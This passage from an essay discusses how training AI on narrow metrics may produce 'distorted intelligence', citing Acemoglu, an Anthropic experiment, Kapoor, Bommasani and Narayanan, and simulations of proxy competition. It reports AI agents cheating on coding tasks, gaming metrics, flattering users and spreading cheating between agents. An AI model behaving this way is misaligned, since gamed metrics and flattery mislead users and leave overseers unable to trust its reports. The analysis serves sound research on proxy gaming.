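The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks something like Christiano's problem has already begun inside AI companies. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames recent AI misbehaviour on training that relentlessly pursues imperfect metrics such as user approval, engagement and task completion. Social media companies did harm through the same preoccupation with a few metrics, and AI systems are far more capable. He suspects the damage spreads within a model, because developers adjust the whole model each time they train it for a new task. A metric for coding could then distort how the model gives legal advice. Acemoglu calls the result distorted intelligence.

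Acemoglu presents this as a suspicion, since nobody can see inside the models well enough to be sure. An Anthropic experiment offers some support: a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse elsewhere. If Acemoglu is right, one general-purpose model could spread the side effects of one company's metrics to hospitals, banks and courts at the same time. The proposed remedy is to use simpler metrics that are harder to game and to confine models to clearly defined fields. Separate models for separate fields might also be less likely to make the same mistakes.

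In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities, although they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. If so, institutions will have longer to respond than Christiano's and Critch's stories allow. Their view still overlaps with those stories. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which resembles Christiano's distinction between goals that are easy and hard to measure, and they urge institutional reform. But organizations that are slow to adopt AI may be as slow to correct a bad measure. The outcome depends on whether people correct measures faster than AI widens the gaps between measures and intentions, and both speeds can vary by institution.

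Experiments have tested parts of the compounding argument. Braganza simulated competition on a single shared proxy, and Vaid showed that cheating spreads between AI agents who can see one another's work. Neither study linked institutions that pursue different measures. A simulation could give a school, a university and an employer a proxy each and let each use the others' numbers. If the three fell short of their goals by more in total when linked than when separate, the measures would be compounding. Researchers could then remove the links one at a time, and the links whose removal helped most would be the best places for an independent check.
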